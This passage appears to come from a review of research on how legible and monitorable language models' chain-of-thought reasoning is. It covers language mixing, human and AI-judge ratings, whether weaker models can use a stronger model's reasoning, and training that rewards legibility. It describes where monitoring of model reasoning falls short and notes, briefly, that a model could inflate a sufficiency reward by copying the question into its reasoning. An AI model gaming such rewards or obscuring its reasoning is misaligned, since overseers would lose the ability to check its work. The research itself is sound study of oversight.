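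Mixing languages can help a model. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) studied QwQ-32B-Preview, which switched languages in 77.4% of its solutions to mathematics problems in Chinese. Often it borrowed a single English term, such as "undefined", that was shorter or less ambiguous than the Chinese one. When the researchers blocked English words, accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points, but on questions from the Chinese college entrance examination the same restriction improved accuracy. Blocking words in a model that has learned to mix languages is harsher than training it to use one language, so the 5.6 points may overstate how much a reward like DeepSeek's would lower accuracy.

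Models can lose much more accuracy when their reasoning has to be readable by people who speak less common languages. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), models that had to reason in Yoruba did so, but their accuracy dropped substantially. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) tested a compromise in which the model reasoned in English but kept names, quotations and key terms in Korean. This usually gave better results than reasoning in either language alone, but a reader who knows only Korean could follow little of it.

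### Measurements on stronger models

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) had an AI judge rate how easily a person could follow five models' reasoning on difficult questions, in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. Average scores ranged from 97.3% for Qwen3 235B to 99.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 99.2%. Evidently, a model can be trained to reason well without its reasoning becoming gibberish. But the judge was shown only reasoning that had led to correct answers, and it could give full marks to a confused argument if a reader could follow it. Kirchner and colleagues had earlier used a harder test, in which people had to tell right solutions from wrong ones.

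In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) asked 100 people to rate reasoning about questions on the timing of events. For how well they could follow each step without confusion, people gave R1's reasoning an average of 3.46 out of 5, summaries of it 4.54, and solutions generated by a simple program 4.84. But R1's reasoning was the best training material for three of the four small models tested, and the program's solutions were among the worst.

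Such ratings partly measure plausibility. Participants also rated the summaries higher than R1's full reasoning for having no major gaps (4.54 against 3.33), although the summaries were supposed to be under 100 words and must have left out many steps.

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested whether weaker models could use a stronger model's reasoning. They gave two small models anywhere from the first few steps of a solution to the whole text, and asked them to finish it. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 open models they compared, at 81%, but ranked 11th for how well the small models did with its reasoning. Emmons and colleagues' judge had scored the same model at 99.7%, so reasoning that is easy to read may still skip steps that a weaker reader needs.

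More accurate models tended to produce reasoning that was less useful to weaker models (a correlation of −0.39), but this was far from a fixed rule. Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the four most accurate models and produced the most useful reasoning. Its reasoning was also easier to check than GPT-OSS-120B's. When a small model looked for naturally occurring mistakes in mathematics solutions, its F1 score was 0.80 on Kimi's and 0.47 on GPT-OSS-120B's. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed mistakes and false alarms.) On graduate-level science questions, more useful reasoning was not easier to check, probably because the small models lacked the necessary knowledge.

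Roytburg and colleagues left out the leading closed models because the models' makers show users only summaries of the reasoning. Outsiders cannot compare these summaries with the original reasoning.

### Training for both at once

In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for reasoning that other models could continue. They cut its reasoning off a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through and gave each partial version to three "listener" models. The reward measured how often the listeners reached the original model's answer, whether or not that answer was correct. The table gives averages for Qwen3-14B over four sets of reasoning problems. An AI judge scored legibility using Emmons and colleagues' method.

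| What training rewarded | Accuracy | Legibility |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 51.3% | 93.2 |
| Correct answers only | 54.0% | 91.1 |
| Agreement with listeners only | 48.1% | 94.7 |
| Both, in a single reward | 49.8% | 93.2 |
| Both, in separate stages | 53.0% | 94.1 |

Training with a single reward for both accuracy and legibility left the model less accurate than before. When training was split into separate stages, the model first learned from the listeners, then practised giving correct final answers, with the training error computed only on those answers. This reduced the loss of accuracy to about one percentage point. However, the differences in legibility are small, and another model judged them.

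Yu and colleagues had more success with a single reward that added their sufficiency score to the reward for correct answers. The reasoning became more sufficient, with no robust loss of accuracy. A model could inflate the sufficiency score by copying the question into its reasoning, but a stricter score that removed such copying also rose.

On eight tasks where the reasoning had become nearly useless, Yu and colleagues first trained the model on explanations written by a stronger one, o3-mini, and then rewarded correct answers as usual. With 512 explanations, sufficiency ended at about 0.75 instead of below 0.1, and accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 50%. Learning to write out the steps made the model better at these puzzles, so there was no trade-off between legibility and accuracy. The gain may not extend to models that already reason well, and the researchers did not test whether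 people could catch more mistakes.
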